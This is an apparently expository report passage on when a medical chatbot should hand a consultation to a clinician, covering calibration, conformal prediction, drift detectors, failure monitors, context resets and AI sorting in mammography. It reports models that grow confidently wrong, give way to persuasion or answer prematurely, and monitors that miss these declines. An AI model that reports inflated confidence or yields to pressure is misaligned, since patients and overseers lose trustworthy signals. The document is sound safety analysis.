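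Calibration differs from the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Ranking can be measured by the area under the curve, used earlier for X-rays. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Assigning confidence at random gives 0.5. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. Model A always states 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't rank its right answers above its wrong ones. Model B states 99% when it is right and 98% when it is wrong, so it ranks perfectly but has an ECE of about 0.19.

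A service that can defer exactly 20 cases in 100 needs only ranking, and with model B it would defer exactly the mistakes. The optimal rule, however, compares the model's chance of being right with the clinician's, which requires calibration. If the clinician is right 90% of the time, a 90% threshold would defer none of model B's cases, not even the mistakes. A developer could use B's past answers to set the threshold at 98.5% instead, but this would work only until something changed the scores. A deferral threshold therefore requires calibration, at least near the threshold, while ranking determines how much the service can gain by deferring selectively.

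### Calibrated overall and wrong at every turn

In this invented example, a model states 80% confidence in each of 100 first-turn answers and 100 third-turn answers. It gets 90 right at the first turn and 70 at the third. Its overall accuracy is therefore 160 out of 200, or 80%, so it is calibrated overall and its pooled expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The ECE for each turn alone is 0.10. A clinician is right 78% of the time at both turns.

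| Who decides | Right at turn 1 | Right at turn 3 | Total of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model throughout | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Clinician throughout | 78 | 78 | 156 |
| Model at turn 1, clinician at turn 3 | 90 | 78 | 168 |

The clinician should take the third-turn cases. But a rule that sends her every case where the model's stated confidence is below 78% would send her none, because that confidence is always 80%. If she were right 82% of the time, a threshold of 82% would send her all 200 cases, including the first-turn cases on which the model does better. The formal definition allows this because it groups answers only by confidence, whereas choosing the better judge requires grouping them by both confidence and turn.

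Calibration can also worsen during a conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B trivia questions and then sent it persuasive messages until it changed its answer. With confidence measured by token probability, expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.4 percentage points at turn 1 and 26.4 at turn 2, but only 9.4 when they pooled all turns. Across three sets of questions, about 24% of the conversations in which confidence rose had moved from a right answer to a wrong one, so rising confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy. The models were small and deliberately pressured, so calibration may suffer much less when a patient simply adds symptoms.

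### Confidence on clinical questions

On exam questions, the better recent models are close to calibrated on average. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and asked each model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 had the second-highest accuracy but ranked fifth of six in calibration.

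The specialty mattered more than the choice between the best models. Averaged over models, the ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. With only 100 questions per specialty, some of that spread is due to chance. An ECE of 0.10 does not imply at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten, contrary to what Boie and colleagues write. A model that states 85% confidence and is right 95% of the time also has an ECE of 0.10, but is wrong only once in 20 answers.

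Models have been weaker at ranking, which means giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 older models on 655 licensing questions and two rewordings of each. Average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. GPT-4o did better than most, at 64.4% and 59.0%, but a gap of about five points makes it hard to separate right answers from wrong ones with a confidence threshold. Token probability may help slightly. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that it had a better Brier score than stated confidence in every model tested, though GPT-4o's score improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome,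 so it reflects both calibration and ranking.

Patients' own theories often leave out the right answer, which exam questions always include. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions, first as written and then with the right option replaced by "insufficient information". On the original questions, GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.9% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.040. When the right option was replaced, it chose "insufficient information" only 19.2% of the time, and its ECE rose to 0.600. The test is a little unfair, because a model that knew the right answer was missing had to choose "insufficient information", which describes a different problem.

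Even so, GPT-5's confidence remained somewhat useful. It was wrong on 80.8% of the altered questions, but both wrong and more than 80% confident on only 18.6%. Sending a clinician every answer with confidence of 80% or less would therefore have caught over three quarters of its errors. The same rule would have caught less than a third of GPT-4o's errors, even though GPT-4o chose the safe option twice as often. But GPT-5's average confidence on ordinary questions was barely above 80%, so the rule would also send clinicians many correct answers.

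Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that clinical details might be missing. GPT-5's confidence hardly changed, which was appropriate because the clinical facts were the same and accuracy was stable. The researchers, however, treat this as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

A model's calibration can fail for only one kind of patient. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was mildly underconfident overall. But when signs of Alzheimer's disease competed with signs of depression, it was right 44.4% of the time at an average confidence of 72.8%. That condition had only nine trials, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

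### Confidence as a consultation proceeds

A model's confidence should rise as it gets more evidence, and on average it does. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) divided 583 cases into six levels of information, from a single exchange or sentence up to the full record, and asked for a diagnosis at each level. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence had a correlation of at least 0.98 with its average accuracy across the six levels on all three datasets. This doesn't show that its confidence matched its accuracy, because confidence that rose from 90% to 95% while accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could produce the same correlation. GPT-4.1's stated confidence separated right diagnoses from wrong ones with an area under the curve of only 0.63 to 0.68.

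Ren and colleagues raised that to between 0.67 and 0.80 with MedConf, which looks up the expected symptoms of the proposed diagnosis, marks each as supported by, missing from or contradicted by the patient's account, and has the model derive its confidence from that list. They also used different confidence measures to determine when a model should stop questioning a simulated patient and name a diagnosis. With token probability, the model stopped after about 5 utterances and was right 24% of the time. With stated confidence, it took 25 utterances and was right 36% of the time, and with MedConf it reached the same accuracy in 18. This shows that a confidence threshold can help determine when a model should keep asking questions, but the experiment did not test handing the case to a human.

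Part of the rise in confidence can come from the conversation getting longer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, gave four open models clues about a hidden city, one at a time, and sometimes replaced a clue with an empty exchange that confirmed only that a hint was valid. After the empty exchange, the probability that Qwen2.5 72B assigned to its answer being true rose from 52% to 67%. The researchers' own measure is based on whether the clues rule out every other answer. On this measure, Llama 3.1 70B's confidence fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue, as it should, but Qwen2.5 72B's confidence fell after real clues too.

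In the same experiments, replacing the transcript with a summary of the clues changed accuracy by less than one point on average, but the sufficiency measure for Qwen2.5 7B dropped from 63% to 13% in a game of twenty questions. A threshold chosen on full transcripts could therefore cause many more deferrals after a reset that leaves the model only a summary, even if accuracy barely changed.

Debating or discussing a problem can also raise models' confidence without improving their answers. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), the models' average stated chance of winning rose from 73% to 83% during a debate, although two opponents can't both be likely to win. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when models discussed a problem together, their confidence rose by 10.5 points when the answer was wrong and by 5.5 points when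 it was right.

Longer reasoning can worsen a model's calibration. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) revealed 1,050 published cases one finding at a time and let models wait or submit a diagnosis. Switching on reasoning mode raised the expected calibration error in all seven models tested this way, slightly in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (from 37 to 40 points) and much more in Qwen3.8-27B (from 31 to 74). With reasoning on, the Qwen model submitted a diagnosis before the evidence was sufficient in 94% of cases, up from 37%, and its accuracy halved.

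### Why recalibration on old cases fails

Recalibration replaces a model's confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence in past cases. If answers at 90% confidence were right 80% of the time, recalibration changes a score of 90% to 80%. This works as long as answers at 90% confidence continue to be right 80% of the time.

The same confidence score can mean different things at different hospitals because the condition is more common at some than at others. The judge from the first section, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, was right in about one referral in 34 at one site and in half of them at another. Recalibrating it at the first site would set its confidence in a referral at 3%, which would be too low at the second site, where 50% of referrals are right.

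A new scanner can do more serious damage by scrambling the order of the scores. Ordinary recalibration can't repair this because it moves scores up or down without changing their order. Recalibration can also fail when the model's errors differ between patient groups. If the model is overconfident for older patients and underconfident for younger ones, a correction fitted to all patients together may change nothing and leave the scores wrong for both groups.

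Zhang, Li and colleagues directly tested whether confidence stays reliable as a conversation gets longer. They trained a small network to read Llama 3.1 8B's confidence from its internal activity. The expected calibration error at turn 2 was still 21.3 points when they fitted the network to all turns pooled, but fell to 2.3 when they fitted it to each turn separately.

### Recalibration by group, reweighting and conformal prediction

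To recalibrate by group, a developer sorts past cases by turn, hospital or patient group, then by confidence, and replaces the stated confidence with the accuracy in each cell. In the pooled example, a stated 80% becomes 90% at turn 1 and 70% at turn 3, so a threshold of 78% now sends the third-turn cases to the clinician. This method requires a lot of data. With 100 past cases, an observed accuracy of 70% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 60% to 79%, so the developer can't yet be sure that the clinician is better. Four hospitals, ten turns and five levels of confidence make 200 cells, each of which needs hundreds of cases with known outcomes. A hospital that has just started using the model has no such cases.

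A developer can reweight old cases to match a new site without knowing any outcomes there. Suppose the model gave 100 old answers with the same stated confidence. It got 95% right on the 80 simple cases and 60% right on the 20 complex ones, for 88% overall. At the new hospital, 30% of cases are simple and 70% are complex. The developer therefore gives each old simple case a weight of 30/80 and each old complex case a weight of 70/20. The estimated accuracy falls to 70.5%, so a clinician who is right 78% of the time should now take these cases instead of the model.

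The method assumes that the model is as accurate on a complex case at the new hospital as it was at the old one. A new scanner would break that assumption. The old data must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the new setting, since reweighting three-turn conversations can't show what happens at turn 9. Large weights also reduce the information the data provides, so 100 old cases here are only about as informative as 39 unweighted ones.

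Conformal prediction takes a different approach and produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, here 90%. It works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 past cases that played no part in training the model.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so that a bad surprise gets a high score.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.85.
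4. For a new patient, keep every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off, which means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

If at turn 1 the model gives the woman with back pain probabilities of 90% for care at home, 8% for a doctor's appointment and 2% for an emergency, the set contains only care at home. If the probabilities at turn 5 are 55%, 30% and 15%, all three answers stay in the set, and the service could hand the case to a person because the model can't narrow them down. Feng and colleagues cite KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person for help on the same principle.

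The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model is. It requires only that the new case and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling among the lowest 90. Any of the shifts described above breaks exchangeability. So does taking ten turns from each of ten patients, because turns from the same conversation resemble one another. A developer who updates the model also has to recompute the old scores, because they no longer apply.

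Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average over all cases, so it can overstate the model's accuracy on the cases it does not defer. Suppose 60 of 100 patients get a set with one answer, which is right for 52 of them, and the other 40 get larger sets, of which 38 contain the right answer. The sets contain the right answer 90% of the time, but if the model decides the single-answer cases and defers the rest, it is right on only 87% of the cases it keeps. Using a separate cut-off for each turn or patient group gives each its own guarantee, but requires as much data as recalibration by group. Weighted versions of the method can correct for a known shift, under the same conditions as reweighting. None of these remedies measures the clinician's accuracy in the new context, which may also have changed.

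### Uncertainty estimates compared with learned deferral

A deferral rule based on the model's uncertainty might be more reliable when the context changes than one learned from old cases. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) tested this on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. It compared two learned-deferral methods with five uncertainty methods. The simplest uncertainty method used the network's output score. The other four produced ten predictions per image from varied versions of the network and deferred when the predictions disagreed.

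They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on images with and without glaucoma, among the images each method did not defer. Good deferral should raise this average. On ordinary test images, both learned methods improved at first but then got worse, one after deferring about 15% of images and the other after about 40%. Three uncertainty methods improved steadily: the simple score, a Bayesian network, and SWAG, which samples networks similar to those that training passed through. A fourth, Monte Carlo dropout, got worse with every increase in deferral, so deferring by an uncertainty estimate does not guarantee better accuracy.

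Wundram and Baumgartner then blurred the images or added noise. Blur made little difference. With noise, only SWAG and the Bayesian network still behaved as intended, and the Bayesian network's uncertainties were so small that a usable threshold would have to be set at the fourth or fifth decimal place. The learned methods became erratic, and one consistently deferred images that it would have classified correctly.

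The result favours uncertainty estimates, but the comparison did little to test the main strength of learned deferral. The training losses used a fixed penalty for deferral instead of records of when a human was right, so the methods could not learn where a clinician is strong or weak. The score also excludes the deferred images. One learned method deferred mostly images with glaucoma, which Wundram and Baumgartner describe as an unwanted shortcut. A screening service might accept this, since it would want a clinician to look at those eyes anyway.

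The most realistic shift was a set of photographs from a camera not used for the training data. Every model failed on them, with areas under the curve between 0.41 and 0.61, and one recognised only 4% of the glaucoma cases. Wundram and Baumgartner judged that testing deferral on these photographs would be meaningless, so the study does not show whether uncertainty would rise enough to send nearly every image to a clinician. A hospital needs to know this, because deferral matters most when the models fail.

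### Confidence as the trigger for a handover

The practical case for using a model's confidence is strong. It is available at every turn, even in a new service that has no records of its clinicians' decisions, and it carries some information about errors. Feng and colleagues predicted which submitted diagnoses were wrong from the model's confidence, the share of the evidence received, and the numbers of findings and candidate diagnoses. Pooled over nine models, the area under the curve was 0.845, and it rose to 0.879 when they added the model's inclination to submit and the swings in its confidence between turns. These pooled figures overstate how well the predictions work for any one model, since no single model exceeded 0.814 with the first set of signals or 0.847 with the second. Pooling probably raises the figures because they include success at distinguishing a weak model's answers from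 a strong model's, which doesn't help a service that runs only one model.

Falling confidence can also give some warning that a model is about to change its answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026), models under repeated persuasion lost confidence progressively before they changed their answers, and those that started with low confidence changed them sooner. But asking models for their confidence made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset, so a service that adds the question should test whether it changes the advice.

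The main objection to a confidence threshold is that it lets through confident errors, which are the most dangerous. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the inflation in stated confidence to a small group of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Measuring confidence by agreement between repeated answers doesn't reliably avoid the problem. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used that measure and found o1, Gemini and DeepSeek models overconfident despite low accuracy. The signal can also disappear during a consultation, since Guo and colleagues found that repeated suggestions can lead a model to answer after it had correctly abstained.

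Choosing between the model and the clinician on duty also requires an estimate of the clinician's reliability, which the model's confidence does not provide, even when it is perfectly calibrated.

On this evidence, a service can reasonably hand a case to a human when the model's confidence is low, though some of those handovers will be unnecessary. It shouldn't keep a case with the model merely because confidence is high. It also needs handover triggers that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as a monitor that checks the whole conversation or a fixed list of warning signs. When the woman reports tingling in both legs at turn 7, she needs to go to hospital even if the model is 95% confident that she has strained a muscle.

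## Detecting a decline and repairing the context

A handover trigger that doesn't rely on the model's confidence needs another way to detect a decline without knowing the right answers. Simple measures of reply quality have mostly failed at this, while monitors trained on many past conversations have done better. When the transcript causes the decline, a service may also be able to repair the context and let the model keep making the judgments.

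### How a drift detector works

A drift detector watches a series of measurements and raises an alarm when they move away from their normal level. One standard detector, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), dates from 1954 and adds up shortfalls. Let x be the quality score of the latest reply, m the normal average and k a small allowance for ordinary variation. After each reply, the detector updates a running total S:

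new S = max(0, old S + m − k − x)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Keeping S at zero or above prevents a long run of good replies from pushing S so low that it would hide a later decline.

Suppose m is 0.80, k is 0.05 and h is 0.50. One poor reply with a score of 0.40 adds 0.35, which is not enough for an alarm, and each normal reply then subtracts 0.05. If the scores drop to 0.60 and stay there, each reply adds 0.15, and the alarm comes on the fourth reply, or on the seventh if h is 1.00. The higher threshold causes fewer false alarms from chance runs of poor replies, but the patient gets three more poor replies before anyone reacts. To choose h, a developer can run the detector on conversations without a decline and take the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 5% of conversations.

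### Accuracy that collapses without warning

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, November 2026) tested whether such detectors could warn of a decline. The first of two experiments used 48 school maths problems, each revealed over four to nine messages. Three models answered with the full transcript in their context and again with only the user's messages. Keeping the model's own replies reduced GPT-4o-mini's success rate at the last turn from 89.6% to 68.8%, and Mistral-7B's from 35.4% to 6.3%. Llama-4 Scout's fell from 95.8% to 85.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Mistral-7B often kept asking for more information after it had everything it needed.

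The second experiment used 100-turn dialogues about budgets, warehouse stock, laboratory samples and project schedules. A message might report that a warehouse had received 40 crates and ask how many it now held. A program kept exact records, so the right answer was known at every turn. Şenol also matched question difficulty to each model in advance and controlled how that difficulty changed, so that the effect of harder questions couldn't be mistaken for a decline.

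With the full transcript, the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. Even in dialogues where the questions stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was only 10% to 14%. In a second condition, the models received only the current message and the program's correct summary of the records. Accuracy over the whole dialogue was then 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

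That gap shows what a reset can do at best, because the program had already done the bookkeeping that the models were failing at. The summary also shortened the context and removed the models' earlier mistakes, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. Şenol expects summaries written by the models to work less well.

The scores that a service could compute without knowing the right answers barely showed the collapse. Consistency is how often repeated answers to the same message agree, stability is how similar their wording is, and coherence is the absence of contradictions between consecutive reasoning steps. The table gives the averages for GPT-4o-mini with the full transcript.

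| | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Consistency did fall, but slowly, and mostly after accuracy had dropped. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. A model that has adopted a wrong account of the facts can keep reasoning from it consistently. In the case of the woman with back pain, a model that has settled on a muscle strain could explain away the tingling and numbness in much the same words each time.

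Detectors applied to these scores also had no normal period to learn from, because the decline began at turn 1. The easy dialogues that should have defined normal behaviour collapsed as well. Within 33 turns, the detectors caught at most 11% of the points where the questions became harder.

Şenol therefore tried again on the dialogues with correct summaries, where accuracy stayed stable until the questions changed. A CUSUM detector that monitored coherence caught the change in 5 of 18 dialogues each for GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3 70B, and in 8 of 18 for Gemma 3 12B. A second detector monitored actual accuracy, which no real service would have. Both detectors raised an alarm in 14 dialogues, and the coherence detector was earlier in only four of them. No quality score gave reliable early warning across the three models.

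These models are small or old by the standards of December 2026, and none of the tasks was medical. The experiment excluded a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, because even the hardest questions were too easy for it, so the results can't show whether stronger models collapse in the same way.

### Why one conversation holds too little data

Even a detector that classified every answer correctly as right or wrong would have trouble detecting a decline from a single conversation. Suppose a model is normally right 80% of the time and the detector checks 20 answers. On average 16 will be right, but the count will often be 13 or 14 by chance. To keep false alarms below 5%, the detector can raise an alarm only when 12 or fewer are right. If accuracy has fallen to 60%, it will miss the decline about four times in ten.

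Şenol derives a formula for the smallest drop that a check of this kind can catch 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

smallest drop = (1.645 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁) ÷ √n

Here n is the number of answers, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much a single answer varies before and after the drop. At accuracy p, this variation is √(p(1 − p)), or 0.4 when p is 80%. Twenty answers can reveal a drop of at least about 24 percentage points. A ten-turn consultation could reveal only a drop of about 34 points or more, such as from 80% to 46%. Checking repeatedly makes detection harder because every check is another chance of a false alarm. In simulations of the actual detectors, a single 100-turn dialogue was long enough to reveal only drops of about 50 points or more.

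Pooling conversations helps because it increases n. With six conversations the formula gives 10 points, and with 18 it gives 5. A service could use pooled data to learn that its chatbot tends to get worse by turn 8, and plan its handovers accordingly. But pooling can't identify the patient who is getting bad advice now, and someone still has to establish which answers were right.

### Monitors that learn from past failures

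A monitor needs less evidence from the current conversation if it has already learned what failing conversations look like. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor on past conversations labelled only with their final outcomes. The five datasets covered customer support, appointment booking, requests for charitable donations, use of software tools and household tasks in a text-based simulation. At its most accurate setting, the monitor correctly predicted success or failure in 78% to 94% of conversations, depending on the dataset.

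The researchers also asked frontier models, such as GPT-5.2, to estimate the chance of failure after each turn. The best of these reached 72% to 97%. Each GPT-5.2 estimate cost one to three cents. That is over a thousand times the cost of the small monitor's estimates, but still trivial compared with the cost of a nurse's time. An outside model may therefore be the easier option for a new medical service with few past cases.

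The main weakness is that warnings may come late. When Baidya and colleagues had models rate every turn of the failed conversations, the models marked only 5% to 11% as highly relevant to the failure. The first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. In a ten-turn consultation, that would be between the sixth and ninth turns, which may be too late if the patient has already acted on the advice. A medical monitor would also need the outcomes of past consultations, which triage services seldom have.

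A model's internal activity may provide earlier signs of a decline. In *Geometry of Divergence*, Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how the list of numbers that represents the conversation inside the model changed from one turn to the next. In failing conversations, successive changes more often pointed in opposite directions. They used this and a related signal to decide when the model should reason at length before acting. The success rate on simulated airline and retail tasks rose from 24.1% to 39.6%.

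Most of that gain didn't need the signal. A fixed rule that switched on long reasoning for only the first two turns averaged about 35% on the same tasks, and the signal added roughly five points. Liang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. Their method also needs access to the model's internals, which a hospital that buys a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

### Resets in ordinary conversations

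False alarms waste less time when they trigger a reset instead of a handover, because no clinician has to read the transcript. This matters if declines are often temporary. *Drift No More?* (2025) models drift as a fluctuation within limits rather than an inevitable decline. If that is right, some alarms will come during a dip that would have passed anyway.

Evidence from ordinary use suggests that models don't need most of the text of their earlier replies. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) took real chatbot conversations and replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary. A GPT-5 judge found that four models, including GPT-5.2, often answered as well as they did with the full transcript, or better. But more than a third of the later messages made sense on their own, which is seldom true of messages in a consultation, where numbness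 at turn 9 matters partly because of the leg pain at turn 3.

Huang and colleagues also found that 14% of GPT-5.2's replies carried over something inappropriate from an earlier reply, such as an invented fact or faulty code. When they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, all 96 errors of the three main types disappeared. Some might have disappeared in a simple rerun too, but the disappearance of all 96 is strong evidence that the content of the replies caused the errors, not the length of the context.

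ERGO combines detection with repair by resetting a conversation when the model's output entropy jumps. *ERGO* (Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with random resets and with resets after every five messages, using Llama 3.1 8B. On database queries, ERGO improved accuracy by 40 points and the fixed schedule improved it by 26, though ERGO made more than twice as many resets. On commands to software tools, ERGO improved accuracy more than either alternative, with fewer resets.

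The main result for GPT-4o is harder to attribute to resets. Its average score rose from 51.4 to 75.6, but ERGO reset it only about once every 51 messages. Tasks had about six messages each, so at most about 12% of them can have included a reset, and resets could explain at most half of the 24-point gain. The lower score came from Laban and colleagues' published results, and other differences between the two sets of runs may explain the rest.

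Khalid and colleagues warn that rewriting a conversation can lose important details. ERGO rewrites only the user's messages, which would be risky in medicine. If a patient replies "both" when the model asks whether the tingling is in one leg or both, her answer can't be understood without the question.

### Restating the case before answering

A less drastic repair keeps the transcript but gathers the facts into one message before the model answers. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, tested this on systems that look up documents before they reply, as a medical chatbot might look up guidelines. They split 750 factual questions into clues and ran 1.5 million simulated conversations with ten models. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely its words matched the right answer. The retrieval systems' scores fell by 11.7% on average when the clues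 arrived one at a time.

Gemma-4-31B kept nearly all its single-turn performance, falling from 44.3 to 43.6. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 57.4 to 52.0 but still scored higher. Gemma's steady average is limited reassurance for a patient, who gets only one run, because the typical gap between its better and worse runs on the same question nearly doubled, from 7.6 points to 15.0.

Handa and Azad then tested three of the models with a final message that repeated all the clues. This recovered 92% to 123% of the loss with three of the seven retrieval methods, which first pick out names or keywords from the message and search for those. It recovered only 7% to 39% with the other four, which search with the message as written. A restatement therefore has to work as a search query as well as a summary. It also has to come at the right time, and nobody knows in advance which message in a consultation will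 be the last. Repeating the facts at every turn avoids that problem and worked about as well with the keyword methods.

### Training the model to handle partial information

Developers can also try to remove the weakness from the model. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, published a training method in May that aims to close the gap between single messages and conversations. It has two stages:

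1. The model trains on example conversations in which the assistant asks for missing facts and answers only once it has them all.
2. The model receives the same problem in two forms, complete in one message and spread over several. Training adjusts its word probabilities for the final answer in the second form until they resemble those in the first, so the model serves as its own teacher.

The researchers applied this to five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On school maths problems, it closed 75% to 100% of the gap between scores in conversation and scores on a single message. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, matching its single-message score of 71.5%. The first stage alone raised it only to 55.6%, partly because the model then waited too often. Prompting the models to wait until they had all the facts helped little and sometimes made performance worse.

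With a little extra training, the models also improved on database queries and software commands, so what they learned seems to transfer to other tasks. Chen and colleagues caution that their simulated users were cooperative and never changed their goals. Medical consultations also differ from the training problems in having no last message that completes the facts. A model that had learned to wait for all the facts might keep asking questions when a patient with a numb groin needs to leave for hospital.

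### What a reset can cure, and who checks the summary

A reset works best when the model is building on its own earlier errors, provided the summary leaves those errors out. It does not help when the questions get harder. Even with a correct summary at every turn, the accuracy of Şenol's models dropped when the questions became harder and recovered when they became easier. If a model fails because the case is difficult, the remedy is a better judge, which may or may not be the clinician.

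When a model answers too early, a reset can remove the hasty answer from the context, but it can't supply the missing facts or undo what the patient did after reading that answer. When the model has accepted a patient's wrong suggestion, whether a reset helps depends on how the summary is worded. "Constipation caused by codeine" preserves the mistake, while "constipation, which she attributes to codeine" leaves the cause open. The patient may also repeat the suggestion in her next message.

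The reset therefore depends on the summary, and somebody has to check it. Şenol's program could guarantee its summaries because deliveries and transfers follow exact rules, but symptoms in a patient's own words do not. The model that wrote the summary is a poor checker because it may repeat the misreading that made the reset necessary. A second model could catch inventions and omissions by comparing each line with the transcript, but it would miss a symptom that nobody asked about.

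The patient is the best judge of whether the summary describes her symptoms correctly, and asking her takes one message. But she can't be expected to notice that it omits something medically important. A clinician can, but only after reading the transcript, which is most of the work of preparing to take over, so the clinician might as well make the judgment too.

A sensible compromise is a fixed form that lists every warning sign as present, absent or not yet asked about. The patient confirms the entries, and a blank next to "bladder" shows that the model has not yet asked about it. The clinician then needs to check only cases where an entry is unclear or an error would be dangerous.

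### Triggers that need no detector

A service can also use handover rules that do not measure the model's reliability. The table applies three of them to the woman with back pain.

| Trigger | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of six turns | After turn 6, before she mentions the tingling | Sends long but harmless conversations to the clinician |
| List of warning signs | Turn 7, or turn 5 if the list includes a bowel change with leg pain | Misses signs that she doesn't mention or the system doesn't recognise |
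| Clinician review every two hours | Up to two hours after turn 7 | Uses clinicians' time on every conversation and may come too late |

A turn limit is the easiest method to run and always triggers, but there is little evidence for any particular number of turns. In the threads from the medical forum, most of the fall in scores had happened by turn 3. In the simulated consultations, further questions stopped helping after about 6 to 12 turns. The first result suggests a much earlier limit than the second, and neither shows that a clinician would have done better after that point.

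Warning signs indicate that the patient may be in danger, so checking for them is useful even if the model never declines. NHFT's back-pain checker already does this. With free text, though, a program has to recognise that "numb when I wipe" means a loss of feeling around the anus. If the chatbot does this, the trigger can fail at the same moment as the chatbot's judgment. A separate program is less likely to fail with the chatbot if it reads the patient's messages and the questions she was answering, but not the chatbot's conclusions.

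Scheduled review is the only one of the three that can catch an unexpected kind of mistake, but it takes a lot of clinician time. At three minutes per transcript, 100 conversations would take five hours. Reviewing a random tenth would take half an hour. That sample is too small to protect each patient, but over several weeks it is enough to show whether the model is getting worse at later turns.

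The rules work better together than alone. Warning signs should trigger an immediate handover or a direct instruction to go to hospital, and a turn limit can catch long conversations in which no warning sign appears. An alarm from a trained monitor is also a reasonable ground for a reset or a handover, but the lack of an alarm should never cancel the other triggers, because a failing model can look steady. In Şenol's dialogues, GPT-4o-mini's repeated answers to the same message were worded more alike in the last 20 turns, when its accuracy was 8%, than in the first five.

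## Sorting cases between AI and radiologists in screening

The strongest field evidence on dividing judgments between AI and clinicians comes from breast cancer screening. CoDoC was tested on old records, but since 2021 radiologists in Sweden, Germany and Spain have used AI scores during ordinary screening, and researchers have checked afterwards which women had cancer. The AI judges each set of images once, so its reliability varies with the image, the scanner and the population, but not with the length of a conversation.

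European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. If they suspect cancer, they recall the woman for further tests. Screening finds cancer in fewer than 1 woman in 100, so most of this work confirms that nothing is wrong.

### From a risk score to a number of readers

The Swedish and Spanish trials used Transpara, a commercial AI system that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The scale is meant to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. A screening service decides in advance how many radiologists will read each examination at a given score. The table counts the readings for 100 examinations spread evenly over the ten scores, excluding meetings about disputed cases.

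| Rule | Read by nobody | Read by one | Read by two | Total readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Second radiologist only at score 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 | 110 |
| AI replaces the second radiologist | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| AI clears scores 1 to 7, two radiologists read the rest | 70 | 0 | 30 | 60 |

The rules differ in how much harm a wrong score can do. If the AI gives an exam with cancer a score of 3, one radiologist still reads the exam under the second and third rules and may find the cancer, but no radiologist reads it under the last rule.

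Sorting can help even when the AI is less accurate than radiologists overall. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports a test on past scans in which the AI alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3%, compared with 87.2% and 93.4% for the average radiologist. When the AI cleared the scans that looked normal and assisted radiologists with the rest, sensitivity rose to 89.8% and specificity to 94.4%.

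### The MASAI trial

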